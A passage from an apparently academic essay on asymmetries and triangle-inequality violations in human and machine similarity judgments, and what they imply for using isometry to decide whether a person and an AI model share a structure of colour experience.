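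There is good evidence that one stimulus can change the experience of another. Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis*, give the example of masking. If a target appears briefly just before a mask, people may not see the target, but if the mask comes first, both can be clearly visible. Attention can also change how a stimulus looks. Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that models of experience as points in a space wrongly assume that people can examine and report their experiences without affecting them.

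Of the possible explanations, this one gives the least reason to reject symmetry. If green changes how orange looks, then orange after green and orange on its own are different experiences. Participants would compare green with an altered orange in one order, and orange with an altered green in the other. The symmetry axiom does not require these two different pairs of points to be equally far apart. The explanation instead contradicts the assumption that each patch corresponds to one experience. In Epping and colleagues' experiment, each of nine colours could follow any of the nine, so there could be as many as 81 experiences of the second patch. A matrix with nine rows would not describe their structure, even if all 81 lay in a metric space.

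Tsuchiya and colleagues would not accept this repair in every case. They distinguish uncertainty caused by noisy measurement, which a cloud of points can represent, from indeterminacy, where an experience has no definite quality until the person attends to it. If some experiences are indeterminate, no point in the space can represent them. An order effect alone does not show that any experience is indeterminate, because ordinary adaptation could also produce one. The researchers propose stricter tests modelled on those in quantum physics.

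Memory is another plausible source, since participants had to compare a colour on the screen with one that had disappeared. If memories of colours drift towards the best examples, people will remember an off-red as closer to focal red than it was. An off-red followed by focal red will then seem more similar than the same pair in reverse order, because the memory of focal red would not drift. This would explain the direction of the asymmetry Rosch found, but Epping and colleagues found the opposite, so simple drift cannot explain their results, at least if their primaries are the best examples.

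Attention may matter as well. In their best model, most participants gave more weight to the second colour than to the first. The longer viewing time for the second colour does not seem to explain this, because limiting it to a quarter of a second made no discernible difference to the ratings.

The remaining possibility is that people see, remember and compare the colours in the same way in both orders, but answer differently. For example, they might favour low numbers whenever the patch in front of them is orange. Corter's letter experiment shows that such effects occur, but its participants named letters rather than rating pairs, so it doesn't show that the effects occur with colours.

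### How the instructions change the geometry

An experiment on midpoints gives more direct evidence that the way people judge can distort a colour space. In *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space* (Ennis and Zaidi, 2019), four observers adjusted a patch until it was halfway between two others. The test relies on a theorem that the two lines joining the midpoints of a quadrilateral's opposite sides always cross at their own midpoints. If colours behave like points in an ordinary flat space, people who start with four colours as the corners and find these midpoints should arrive at the same final colour along both lines.

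Ennis and Zaidi first asked observers to choose, from all the colours equally similar to the two ends, the one most similar to both. In all but one case, the final colours did not come close to matching. The researchers then gave the same observers the same colours but asked them to find the point halfway between the ends on both the red-green and blue-yellow dimensions. This time, the final colours coincided for every observer.

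The stimuli had not changed, so the violations probably came from how people judged them. Without guidance, people may have changed their standard of similarity from one pair of colours to the next, as they seem to do when comparing Jamaica with Cuba and then Cuba with Russia. This supports the idea that experience could have a more orderly structure than unguided ratings suggest.

The new instructions told people to use two dimensions and to split each in half, so the orderly result may reflect the coordinates the experimenters supplied rather than a structure that was already there. The midpoint test also concerns a different property from the metric axioms. A space can satisfy all three axioms and still fail the test, or pass it without having a single measure of distance. Ennis and Zaidi conclude only that colour space is affine under the new instructions, which means that people can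 compare distances along the same line or parallel lines, but not between lines in different directions.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Varying the time between showing the two colours would help show where the asymmetry comes from. If the first colour temporarily alters how the second looks, the asymmetry should shrink as the delay gets longer and the effect wears off. If the asymmetry comes from memory, it should grow as the memory fades or drifts. If it comes from a habit of answering in a certain way, it should not depend on the delay.

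Researchers could also ask people to match the second colour while it is still visible, by adjusting another patch until the two look the same. Afraz and Hasantash (2021) explain in *Reply to Lev-Ari* why they chose colour matching over reaction times as their working definition of colour perception. If people choose a different match for orange when it follows green, green has probably changed how orange looks. The experimenters should show the two colours in different places to rule out a simple afterimage.

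Reversing the scale would help identify response habits. Half of the participants would use high numbers for similar colours, and the other half for different ones. A preference for low numbers when orange is on the screen would make one group rate orange as more different from the first colour and the other group rate it as more similar.

| Source of the asymmetry | Longer gap | Match for the second colour | Reversed scale |
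|---|---|---|---|
| The second colour looks different | Asymmetry shrinks | Shifts | Same direction |
| Memory of the first colour | Asymmetry grows | No shift | Same direction |
| Preference for certain numbers | No change | No shift | Opposite direction |

Real results might be harder to interpret because the violations could have more than one source. Attention, for example, could change both how a colour looks and how much it counts in the comparison. Someone might also be more willing to call colours "similar" when orange comes second. Reversing the scale would not reveal that habit, because it doesn't depend on which numbers mean "similar".

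Replacing ratings with another task is of limited help. Kob suggests reaction times and arranging items in space as more intuitive measures, which may involve less processing after perception. But distances on a flat surface always obey the metric axioms, so arranging colours on one would hide any violations, whether they came from the experience or the report. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues note that arrangements and pairwise ratings can produce different structures, possibly because people compare the items by different criteria.

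*Auditory perceptual maps in humans and mice share common structures* compares people's similarity ratings for sounds with similarities calculated from their choices in a discrimination task, another approach that could be useful for colours. Two sounds count as similar if people respond to them in the same way about equally often. The calculated similarities varied markedly between people and between versions of the task. The calculation uses the difference between two response rates, so it gives one number for each pair and cannot reveal an asymmetry. Discrimination is also an imperfect measure of experience because, as Kob points out, perception may register finer differences than people consciously experience.

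### Noise, and whether similarity judgments reveal experience

A simpler possibility is that some differences between ratings come from noise. In 2025, Moriguchi and colleagues published colour similarity judgments from a large sample of children and adults, and concluded that the structure of colour experience emerges early and changes subtly as children grow older. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, replied that the changes could come entirely from younger children answering less reliably.

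They tested this by simulating each child from a randomly chosen adult's ratings, replacing some with random answers and adding variation to the rest. The share of random answers fell from 20 per cent at age 3 to 5 per cent at age 12. The simulated children showed the same apparent changes with age as the real ones, although their underlying ratings came from adults.

Noise can shift an average because a rating scale has ends. Suppose everyone thinks red and blue deserve a 1, the lowest similarity rating on a scale from 1 to 4. Random answers average 2.5, so a group that answers at random 20 per cent of the time will average 1.3, and a group that does so 5 per cent of the time will average about 1.1. If the first group were younger children, they would seem to find red and blue more alike when they were only less consistent. Bosten and Franklin showed that noise is enough to produce the pattern,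 so the pattern is not evidence that perceived similarity changes with age, though this does not prove that noise caused it.

The same process could create asymmetries. Suppose two colours deserve a 7 on Epping and colleagues' scale in either order, but one is easier to remember. If people answer at random 5 per cent of the time when the memorable colour comes first and 15 per cent when it comes second, the averages will be about 6.8 and 6.5. The asymmetry would be repeatable, but it would come from differences in how reliably people answer rather than in how similar the colours look.

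Epping and colleagues point out that the pairs with significant asymmetries were not those for which people's asymmetries varied most. This makes it less likely that the asymmetries arose by chance, but one order could still be noisier than the other. Each person rated every sequence four times, so the data could show whether the ratings in one order are more scattered.

Bosten and Franklin also make the more basic objection that similarity tasks cannot isolate the processes specific to colour experience. The visual system represents colour at many levels, from the cones in the eye to widespread activity in the cortex, and a change at any of them could affect similarity judgments. Models of basic colour signals can also account well for the spaces that MDS produces.

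A structuralist can reply that early signals help to cause colour experience, so their similar structure is no surprise. The judgments could still be about experience even if they can be predicted from the cones. Kob accepts that nobody can yet measure experience directly, and claims only that methods like these give an approximate measure of its structure. But the objection shows that a structure in the judgments may come from somewhere other than experience.

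Bosten and Franklin's objection applies equally to judgments that violate the metric axioms and judgments that obey them. If similarity judgments cannot isolate experience, then asymmetric judgments do not show that experience is asymmetric, and judgments that form a neat colour circle are no evidence that experience has that shape. A defender of the isometry criterion therefore cannot use this objection to dismiss Tversky's violations and still rely on the same kind of judgments to establish the human space that a machine is supposed to match.

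## Whether machines show the same violations

When researchers ask whether an asymmetry lies in a person's experience, they have only the person's report to go on. With a machine, they can ask how alike two items are and also measure the distance between its internal states for those items. The two results may differ, and only the answers can be asymmetric under the usual distance measures, which give the same value in both directions.

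### Internal distances and prompted answers

A neural network represents each word or image as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers usually compare vectors by Euclidean distance or by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Both measures give the same result whichever vector comes first, so under either one North Korea is exactly as similar to China as China is to North Korea, however the network is trained.

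Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, but 1 minus the cosine, which researchers often use as a measure of dissimilarity, does not. If three vectors point at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the dissimilarity is 0.29 between each neighboring pair and 1 between the outer two, which is more than the other two combined. A violation in a machine's dissimilarity matrix may therefore come from the formula alone, in which case converting the cosines back to angles removes it.

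Prompted answers have no such constraints, so a chatbot can rate North Korea's similarity to China as 15 and China's similarity to North Korea as 12. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared internal similarities with prompted answers in 32 small and medium-sized language models. It counted how often each measure agreed with the majority of human raters about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third, across 2,539 sets of words.

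| Model (billions of parameters) | Internal similarities | Prompted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5) | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 82% | 82% |

The average person agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time. The internal figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer of the network matched people best. Even so, the smallest models clearly contained information about similarity that did not reach their answers. Comparing these models with people by their internal states would show a good match, but comparing them by their answers would show almost none. In the larger models, the two measures agreed with people equally often, though not necessarily on the same words.

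### Recent tests of order and context

Order can affect a model's answers where it doesn't affect people's. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude on a task that presented either a man or a woman first. The order had a small but significant effect on GPT-4o's evaluations in both versions of the task (r = .21 and .28), but no effect on people's or Claude's. The task did not involve similarity, however.

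*Utility Engineering* (2025) suggests that some order effects arise because a language model that has to choose between two options without a clear preference may always pick whichever is labeled A. The evidence is that averaging a model's choices over both orders made its other choices easier to predict. These effects were rarer in larger models but remained in the leading models of the time.

This habit could distort tasks like Linhardt and colleagues', where the model chooses between two words. It is less likely to cause asymmetric ratings, because a rating task offers no options to favour. Averaging over both orders removes the habit's effect, but it would also remove any human-like asymmetry, which is what anyone testing Tversky's claim is looking for.

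Vision models raise the question of context. Most of them give each image one fixed vector, so the similarity of two images cannot depend on what else is in view. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let a further image change the similarities. Their formula is

s(i,j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors of the two images and A_c is a table of weights that a small network calculates from the context image c. In one example, the images show a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. The model without context pairs the cart with the canoe, since both are vehicles, and treats the dog as the odd one out. When the context is a picture of a deer, the new model gives more weight to what animals have in common and picks the canoe, as people did. Across several vision models, adding context improved predictions of human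 choices by up to 15 per cent.

The improvement is weaker evidence for a Tversky-style context effect than it seems. In the original experiment, people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues treated an unpicked image as the odd one out and the central image as context. But people had compared the dog and the cart with the deer in the centre, not with each other. A model that ignores the deer lacks the image people were asked to compare the others with, so it would do worse even if the deer didn't change how similar the dog and the cart are.

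The formula also cannot produce asymmetry. Born and colleagues require A_c to be symmetric, so swapping the two images never changes the result. They note that asymmetry should matter in tasks where people compare an image with a reference, and leave it to future work.

### Tversky's countries again

Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of asymmetry in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*. They gave the 21 pairs of countries from Tversky and Gati's study to eight language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They used three wordings and four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are), which made 96 combinations of model, wording and temperature. For each combination, they tested whether ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

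They also set a second criterion. When a single prompt asked for both orders, the two ratings should not differ significantly, because the researchers expected that most people would then give the same number twice. The text of the paper counts nine combinations that met both criteria, but its table lists only eight:

| Model | Temperature | Wording | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | How similar are A and B? | .024 |
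| Mistral 7B | 1.5 | How similar are A and B? | .046 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | How similar are A and B? | .017 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.001 | Is A similar to B? | .022 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 | Is A similar to B? | .018 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | Degree to which A is similar to B | .036 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.5 | Degree to which A is similar to B | .034 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | Degree to which A is similar to B | .035 |

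Even if order had no effect, about five of the 96 tests would be significant by chance. If the tests were independent, eight or more would be significant about 11 per cent of the time, and nine or more about 5 per cent. They are not independent, because the same model gives similar answers at two similar temperatures, and this makes a cluster of chance results more likely. No p value is close to the .0005 that a standard correction for 96 tests would require.

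The pattern also doesn't fit Tversky's theory. Three of the eight combinations used the wording "how similar are A and B", which names no subject or referent, so Tversky would have expected no asymmetry there. With the wording closest to the original study, GPT-4 appears in the table at one of four temperatures. Uprety and colleagues conclude that the models mostly showed no significant asymmetry.

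Whether that makes the models unlike people depends on which human data they are compared with. Uprety and colleagues used Tversky and Gati's original result as the standard. But the much larger replication in *Many Labs 2* found practically no asymmetry when each person rated only one order, and later studies found asymmetry only when each person rated both. By those results, a human-like model should give symmetric ratings when each order has its own prompt and asymmetric ratings when one prompt asks for both, which is the opposite of what Uprety and colleagues' criteria require.

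The models in this test date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind current ones. If order effects shrink as models improve, repeating the test might show even less asymmetry, but the evidence for that trend comes from choices, not similarity ratings.

### Why word vectors failed

The argument that machines cannot match human asymmetries began with simpler systems. In *Topics in Semantic Representation*, Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007) studied latent semantic analysis, which gives each word a vector based on the documents it appears in. They compared the cosines between these vectors with data from a word association task, where people see a word and give the first other word that comes to mind.

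The human word associations were very asymmetric. People often say "beer" in response to "keg" but rarely say "keg" in response to "beer". In 86 per cent of 45,063 associated pairs, one direction was at least ten times as likely as the other. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it could not reproduce this asymmetry.

The data also contained chains like "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle", in which each word brings the next to mind but the first does not suggest the last. Cosines limit such chains, because if two neighbouring pairs each have a cosine of 0.8, the cosine of the outer pair must be at least 0.8² − 0.6² = 0.28. The limit has little effect when the cosines are below about 0.7, so placing words fairly far apart can avoid most conflicts. But latent semantic analysis still ranked "buckle" as the 41st closest of 4,470 words to "asteroid", ahead of "impact".

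Griffiths and colleagues' alternative was a topic model, which treats a topic as a set of probabilities for words. The association from one word to another is the probability of the second word given the first:

P(w₂ | w₁) = Σ P(w₂ | topic) × P(topic | w₁)

where the sum runs over all topics. Suppose "asteroid" occurs only in an astronomy topic, and "belt" is equally likely to come from astronomy or clothing. Let the probability of "belt" be 0.1 in both topics, and that of "buckle" 0.1 in clothing and 0 in astronomy. Then "asteroid" leads to "belt" with probability 0.1, and "belt" leads to "buckle" with probability 0.05, but "asteroid" never leads to "buckle".

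The topic model predicted the direction of 79.8 per cent of the asymmetric pairs, but guessing that people name the more common word more often gets 79.4 per cent right, and the difference was not significant. The task also creates asymmetry. People give only one answer, so a word with many strong associates, like "beer", can rarely lead to any particular one of them. This resembles the substitution effect in Tversky's study of faces, and it means that asymmetric associations do not necessarily reflect asymmetric similarities.

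Newer word vectors had the same difficulty. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, tested two popular systems, word2vec and GloVe, and tried to rescue them by turning the vectors into probabilities:

P(w₂ | w₁) = e^(w₁·w₂) ÷ Z(w₁)

Here w₁·w₂ is the inner product of the vectors (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), and Z(w₁) is the sum of e^(w₁·w) over every word w. The top of the fraction is the same in both directions, so any asymmetry must come from Z. Suppose the top is 7.4 for "cat" and "animal". Suppose also that Z is 50 for "cat" and 200 for "animal", because "animal" is close to more words. Then the probability of "animal" given "cat" is 0.15, and the probability of "cat" given "animal" is 0.04.

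With GloVe, these probabilities predicted fairly well how asymmetric the human associations were (a correlation of 0.48, against 0.20 for word2vec). But they did not reproduce chains like "asteroid", "belt" and "buckle". The formula has the same form as Nosofsky's item bias, so it cannot produce asymmetries that run in a circle.

*Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* extended the criticism from words to relations. Word vectors can represent a relation as the difference between two vectors, so that the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the step from "man" to "woman". The cosine between two difference vectors is the same in either order. But swapping two word pairs significantly changed people's ratings of how similar their relations were in 77 of 500 comparisons, when chance would produce about 25. For example, "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" averaged 4.76 out of 7 in that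 order and 2.36 in reverse. In the first order, people can take both pairs to name a state and something a person in that state would rather not do. In the second, they may start from the idea that running causes exhaustion, which has no parallel in smiling and anger.

The study's evidence on the triangle inequality is less decisive. For sets of analogies in which people rated two comparisons highly and the third poorly, word2vec and GloVe predicted no significant difference between the three. But a space can place two pairs of items close together and the third further apart, so the geometry didn't require these poor predictions.

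### The same vectors, read differently

Griffiths and colleagues attributed the problem to the cosine measure rather than to what the system had learned. The inner product, unlike the cosine, is not constrained by the triangle inequality. When they used it on the same vectors, a chain of strong associations no longer forced the words at its ends to be similar.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, show how much the choice of measure matters. They took internal states from BERT, an early language model, and trained a classifier to identify the word each state belonged to. They defined the similarity of "burgundy" to "red" as the probability that the classifier labels a "burgundy" state as "red". This measure can be asymmetric. For example, the classifier is more likely to mistake "cat" for "animal" than "animal" for "cat". The measure also matched human ratings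 somewhat better than cosines did on three standard tests, with correlations of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.44 against 0.59, 0.54 and 0.39. But those tests have only one human rating for each pair of words, so they cannot show whether the asymmetries are human-like. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) instead builds the asymmetry into the network itself, using Tversky's formula.

Modern language models don't give each word a single vector. In most chatbots, the internal state for a word depends on the words before it. If a prompt mentions North Korea and then China, the state for China reflects the mention of North Korea, but not vice versa. Reversing the order can therefore change the distance between the two states. This doesn't violate the symmetry axiom, because the two orders involve different pairs of points, as they do when one colour changes how the next one looks.

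### What a human-like asymmetry would show

If a current model rated North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea, it might be repeating its training text. The example is famous, and several of the papers above retell it. Even without those papers, a model could learn the asymmetry from ordinary writing. The students in Tversky's study overwhelmingly preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China, and if other writers share that preference, the training text contains that order far more often than the other.

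Colours have the same problem. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which GPT-4's similarity ratings reproduced the colour wheel, although the model had never seen a colour. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) treats such ratings as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. People write that burgundy is a shade of red, but not the reverse, so a model could learn both the colour wheel and the asymmetries from text.

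A better test would use invented items, described in the prompt, that the model could not have read about. Researchers could give one item more features, or mention it more often, and see whether similarity ratings rise when that item is the referent. A positive result would suggest that the model compares items roughly as Tversky proposed. It would not show that the model has experiences, since the contrast model does not require them. Symmetric ratings would be just as hard to interpret, because a model may have learned from text that similarity is supposed to be symmetric.

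Researchers could also find out where in the model an asymmetry arises. Ku and colleagues describe activation patching, which replaces the internal activity at one point in a network to test what that activity does. If replacing the states for the two countries removed the asymmetry, then the asymmetry would depend on how the model represents the countries. If only changes to later steps removed it, it would come from how the model turns the comparison into a number. This distinction is close to the one between experience and report, and it is much easier to test in a model than in people. But calling the earlier states the model's experience would be an assumption, since nobody knows which of its states, if any, correspond to experience.

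## What the violations do to isometry as a criterion of sameness

Under the isometry criterion, two systems share an experiential structure if their distances match. Judgments that violate the metric axioms are not distances, so researchers have to convert them to distances before applying the criterion. Each violation needs its own conversion, and each conversion can change which systems match.

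### Averaging the two orders

Suppose three systems rate how different red and pink are, in both orders.

| System | Red compared with pink | Pink compared with red | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 5 |

A and C have opposite asymmetries, and B has none. An isometry needs one distance for each pair, so researchers average the distances for the two orders. All three systems then have a distance of 5 and count as the same under the criterion.

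Any table of ratings can be split like this into the average of the two orders and the difference between them, and an isometry uses only the average. The 93 colours that Kawakita and colleagues used form 8,556 ordered pairs but only 4,278 distances. Because they averaged the ratings for each pair, the match between people and GPT-4 would have been the same if the two had opposite asymmetries. Pooling people can hide asymmetries before the two orders are averaged. If half of a group rates like A and half like C, the group's average is 5 in both orders, the same as B's.

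Whether B matches the others also depends on the kind of average. The geometric mean, which Marjieh and colleagues used for their enzyme data, gives A and C each a distance of 4.9 and B a distance of 5, so B no longer matches them exactly.

Averaging can produce false matches but not false mismatches. If two systems' ratings agree in both orders, their averages agree too, so a mismatch between the averages means the original ratings did not match.

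The asymmetries could also rule out some matches that distances allow. On a perfectly regular hue circle, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue, swapping yellow and blue while leaving red and green in place keeps every distance the same. Distances alone therefore cannot show whether one person's yellow corresponds to another's yellow or to their blue. If both people rated blue as more different from red than red from blue, but gave red and yellow the same rating in both orders, the swap would no longer fit. Averaging the ratings from the two orders would remove the asymmetry that rules out the swap.

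### Choosing a constant

Adding a large enough constant to every rating removes all violations of the triangle inequality, but the judgments do not determine which constant to add. The invented ratings for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia are one example.

| Repair | Jamaica–Cuba | Cuba–Russia | Jamaica–Russia | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 9 | Impossible |
| Add 4 | 6 | 7 | 13 | Straight line |
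| Add 10 | 12 | 13 | 19 | Triangle with a largest angle of 99° |
| Add 100 | 102 | 103 | 109 | Almost equilateral triangle |

No two of these shapes are isometric, even after a change of unit, because their proportions differ. The larger the constant, the closer the three countries come to being equally far apart.

Two rules for choosing the additive constant can both sound reasonable and still disagree about whether a person and a machine match. Suppose the person's dissimilarity ratings for three items are 2, 3 and 9, and the machine's are 6, 7 and 13. If researchers add the smallest constant each system needs to satisfy the triangle inequality, they add 4 to the person's ratings and 0 to the machine's, and the two match exactly. If they add 4 to both, the person's distances are 6, 7 and 13 but the machine's are 10, 11 and 17, so the two don't match.

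Another drawback of always using the smallest constant is that it depends entirely on the worst violation, which may be a mistake. If the 9 should have been an 8, the constant falls from 4 to 3, and every distance in the space changes. A set of 93 colours contains 129,766 groups of three, any one of which could set the constant for the whole set.

Researchers could also repair the ratings without adding a constant. For spaces made of separate items, *Engineering Sentience* suggests that the distance might be the shortest path through a network. By that rule, the distance from Jamaica to Russia would be 5, the length of the route through Cuba. The three countries would again lie on a straight line, but with distances of 2, 3 and 5 instead of 6, 7 and 13.

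Colours seem to raise a different problem. ScienceAlert describes research on "diminishing returns" in colour perception, the tendency to see a large colour difference as less than the sum of the small differences that make it up. The triangle inequality then holds easily, but it becomes unclear which distance to compare. Suppose two systems both judge orange to be 1 away from red and 1 away from yellow, but one judges red and yellow to be 1.5 apart and the other 2. The systems match if distance means the sum of the small steps, but not if it means the direct judgment of red and yellow.

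### Matching in more than one context

Context effects make it unclear which spaces to compare. A person and a machine may each rate the differences between three colours one way when only reddish colours are in view, and another way when greens and blues are added.

| Colours in view | System | Red–orange | Red–pink | Orange–pink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddish only | Person | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Reddish only | Machine | 4 | 5 | 6 |
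| Greens and blues added | Person | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Greens and blues added | Machine | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The reddish colours move closer together for the person, as Tversky's extension effect would suggest, though the change here is much larger than any he found. The machine's distances stay the same, as they would in most vision models. The two systems match in the first context but not in the second, even if researchers relabel the colours or change the unit.

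A defender of the criterion can limit the claim to one context and say, for example, that the two systems share a structure when only reddish colours are in view. That is much weaker than claiming that they share a structure of colour experience. The defender could instead require a match in every context, but 93 colours can form about 10²⁸ different sets, so researchers could only ever test a sample.

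They would also have to keep the same pairing of items throughout. In the earlier example, Austria was 2 from Sweden and 3 from Hungary in one list, and 3 from Sweden and 2 from Hungary in the other, while Sweden and Hungary were always 4 apart. A machine with fixed distances of 2, 3 and 4 could match the person in both lists, but only by pairing the person's Sweden with its own Sweden in the first list and with its own Hungary in the second. A separate isometry for each context is therefore too easy to find.

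A defender can sometimes avoid the problem by counting more experiences. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues point out that context can change how something looks, as in the checker-shadow illusion, where the apparent lighting changes the shade that people see. If a grey square looks different in shadow, it produces a different experience there and should have its own point in the space. But showing 93 colours in ten surroundings would raise the number of points from 93 to 930, and the number of distances to measure from 4,278 to 431,985. The solution also works only if context changes how the items look, and not just how people compare them.

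### Small violations and near matches

For simple sensory qualities, the violations may be too small to matter. Epping and colleagues found few reliable order effects between colours, and their modelling suggests that asymmetry explains little of a metric model's error. A plain three-dimensional scaling model typically missed a person's rating by about 1.5 points on a 0-to-7 scale. Giving each colour its own bias, which allows asymmetries, reduced the error only to about 1.4 points. Much of the remaining error probably comes from inconsistent answers and differences between people.

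Distances also predict many of the choices people make about colours. In *A Quantitative Theory of Human Color Choices*, Komarova and Jameson (2013) had 52 people pick the odd one out of three colours. Distances in LAB coordinates explained 81 per cent of the choices across all colours, but only 66 per cent for blues. The researchers could not attribute the rest to differences between people or to inconsistency within them, which suggests that LAB omits some influence people share. This is evidence against LAB rather than against metrics in general. But LAB failed almost completely in Kawakita and colleagues' matching test, so a metric that predicts choices fairly well can still be nearly useless for finding an isometry.

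The defence is weaker for more complex experiences. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, argue that similarity judgments work best for qualities that people cannot break down by introspection, such as colours and the timbres of instruments. By contrast, people can compare faces by size, colour or emotional expression, and may not use the same basis each time. Simple tastes and smells may also be suitable, but less is known about how they relate to one another. For example, Hendren and colleagues say it is not obvious whether most people would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

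A defender can also relax the criterion. Kob stresses that structural similarity is a matter of degree, so two systems can have similar structures without an exact isometry. This is surely right for real data, since noise would prevent an exact match even between two sessions with the same person. But a relaxed criterion needs a measure of closeness and a threshold, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. In Kawakita and colleagues' study, RGB, a simple system of screen colours, correlated with human ratings almost as well as GPT-3.5 did, but when colours were matched without using their labels, RGB matched fewer than half as many as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's mistakes were also milder than one would expect from its low matching rate, because it tended to pair a colour with a similar one. Kawakita and colleagues warn that even a correlation of 0.9 can reflect agreement about broad categories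 with no match between individual items.

One way to set the limit would be to compare people with each other. A machine would count as a near match if its colour structure matched that of people with typical colour vision about as closely as two groups of those people match each other. The limit should also exclude people whose experience probably differs, such as the colour-blind participants in *Is my "red" your "red"?*.

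A near match cannot amount to sameness, wherever researchers set the limit on how much the distances may differ. If one system has the same structure as a second, and the second has the same structure as a third, then the first and third must also have the same structure. Near matches can fail this condition. Suppose three systems put red and green 4, 5 and 6 units apart, and the limit is a difference of 1. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by 2, so they do not match. A near-isometry can therefore be a measure of how similar two structures are, or evidence that they have a common source, but it cannot define what it is for two systems to have the same structure.

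Researchers should also calculate the misfit before they average the ratings from the two orders. Otherwise systems A and C would have a misfit of 0, even though their original ratings differ by 2 points in each order.

### Adjustable weights

Kob responds to context effects by letting researchers adjust the weights of the dimensions. They could then use the criterion to compare systems with the weights that suit each context.

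Adjustable weights are a danger because they can make almost any machine match. Suppose a machine's colours differ on two dimensions, so that red and orange are 1 apart on the first, red and pink are 1 apart on the second, and orange and pink are 1 apart on both. If the differences are added, the distances for red–orange, red–pink and orange–pink are 1, 1 and 2. One person's distances for the same pairs are 1, 3 and 4, and another's are 2, 2 and 4. Weighting the machine's dimensions by 1 and 3 matches the first person exactly, and weighting both by 2 matches the second. The machine then shares a structure with each person, even though the two people do not share one. To avoid this, researchers would have to fix the weights using one set of colours and then test the match on another.

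In *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared*, Decock and Douven defend a more flexible version that draws on Peter Gärdenfors's work. People have many similarity spaces, such as one for colour and others for shape, and each context activates some of them and sets the distances within them. They take an example from Nelson Goodman, in which people look at luggage in an airport. A spectator may notice the bags' shape and colour, a pilot cares more about their weight, and a passenger cares more about who owns them and where they are going. The three would group the bags differently, but each could be using a valid metric.

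Decock and Douven extend this to asymmetry. They suggest that comparing China with North Korea may activate different spaces from comparing North Korea with China, or set different distances within the same spaces. This saves the symmetry axiom, since each space can be symmetric, but it undermines the isometry criterion. If every ordered comparison can have its own space, researchers have measured only one distance in each, and a single positive distance cannot violate any of the axioms. The claim that experience has a metric could then not be refuted, but two systems would have no larger structure to share.

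### Does the metric belong to experience?

A defender may instead say that the metric is meant to describe experienced similarity, not judgments of similarity. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020) states this view clearly. Integrated information theory (IIT) proposes that the quality of an experience corresponds to the causal structure of the system that has it. In the paper's version of the theory, experiences are elements of a mathematical space, and the distance between two of them should reflect how similar the subject experiences them to be.

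This requirement does not make the distances symmetric. If pink feels more like red than red feels like pink, a function that mirrors the experience must be asymmetric too. Kleiner and Ludwig mention IIT as a theory whose distance function lacks symmetry. The defender therefore needs a separate reason to think that felt similarity obeys the axioms when judged similarity does not. The evidence on where the violations arise doesn't settle whether felt similarity obeys them.

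Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that the asymmetries are evidence about experience. They accept that many models can explain a single asymmetry, such as the one between China and North Korea, but they find a consistent pattern across many colours harder to reconcile with treating experiences as points in a space. They consider the usual additions to such models arguably ad hoc. In their view, researchers often average the asymmetries away mainly for convenience, because testing both orders doubles the number of trials and popular methods such as multidimensional scaling need a symmetric matrix.

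Structuralists treat the pattern in the averaged ratings as evidence about the structure of experience. The asymmetries come from the same people doing the same task, so it would be arbitrary to ignore them without some sign that they have a different source.

A pattern alone does not identify its source, though. Nine response biases, one for each colour, could produce a consistent pattern across all 36 pairs without any asymmetry in experience. This explanation can be tested, because it rules out asymmetries that run in a circle. In Epping and colleagues' data, the scaling model with biases had a lower squared error than the best quantum model (601 against 659). The quantum model ranked higher only because it needed one adjustable parameter instead of nine. The colour data so far contain too few reliable asymmetries to show a pattern that would decide the issue.

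### Kleiner and Ludwig's condition

According to Kleiner and Ludwig, earlier researchers in effect counted a mathematical structure as belonging to experience if its elements corresponded to aspects of experience and its axioms held. Kleiner and Ludwig think this is enough for the structure to describe experience, but not for it to be a structure of experience. For that, some aspect of the experience must change exactly when the structure is not preserved.

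Their example uses three coloured chips, one of which is a fixed reference. Suppose the left chip looks less similar to the reference than the right chip does. The feeling that it is less similar is an aspect of the experience. Swapping the colours of the left and right chips reverses the order of similarity, and the feeling goes away. Replacing both colours with others that keep the same order preserves the feeling. The feeling changes exactly when the order does, so the order of similarity belongs to the experience.

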